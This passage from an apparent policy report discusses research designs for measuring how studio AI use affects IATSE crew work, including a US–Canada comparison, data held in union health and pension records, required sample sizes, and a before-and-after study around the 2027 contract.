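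Researchers could also compare how studios use AI in the United States and Canada. John Lewis, IATSE's director of Canadian affairs, said that companies with members in both countries "may choose to deploy certain AI technologies in different jurisdictions but not in others". The same studio often makes one series in Los Angeles and another in Vancouver. Both have IATSE crews, but their writers and actors work under different agreements. Any comparison would have to allow for tax credits, which already influence where studios film.

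Public data can't support any of these designs. Netflix's 300 titles aren't broken down by craft, job counts don't record AI use, and occupational data put assistant directors and coordinators in categories too broad to separate them. But the union and the studios probably hold most of what researchers would need. Employers pay into the industry's health and pension plans according to the hours each person works, so the plans' records should show hours by craft and production. IATSE can also ask employers about AI at their quarterly meetings, but the confidentiality agreements may stop it from sharing the answers with Mozilla's researchers without the studios' consent.

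A study would also need about 160 productions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 45 and 30 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is roughly every scripted production filmed in Los Angeles County and released in 2024. Researchers would therefore need national data or several years of records, and even then they would miss a small effect.

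If IATSE wins stronger limits on AI in 2027, researchers could compare crew tasks before and after the new contract, using non-union productions as a control. The comparison would require records of how studios use AI in each craft before August 2027. Those records should begin well before negotiations, because studios that expect new limits might rush to adopt AI first.
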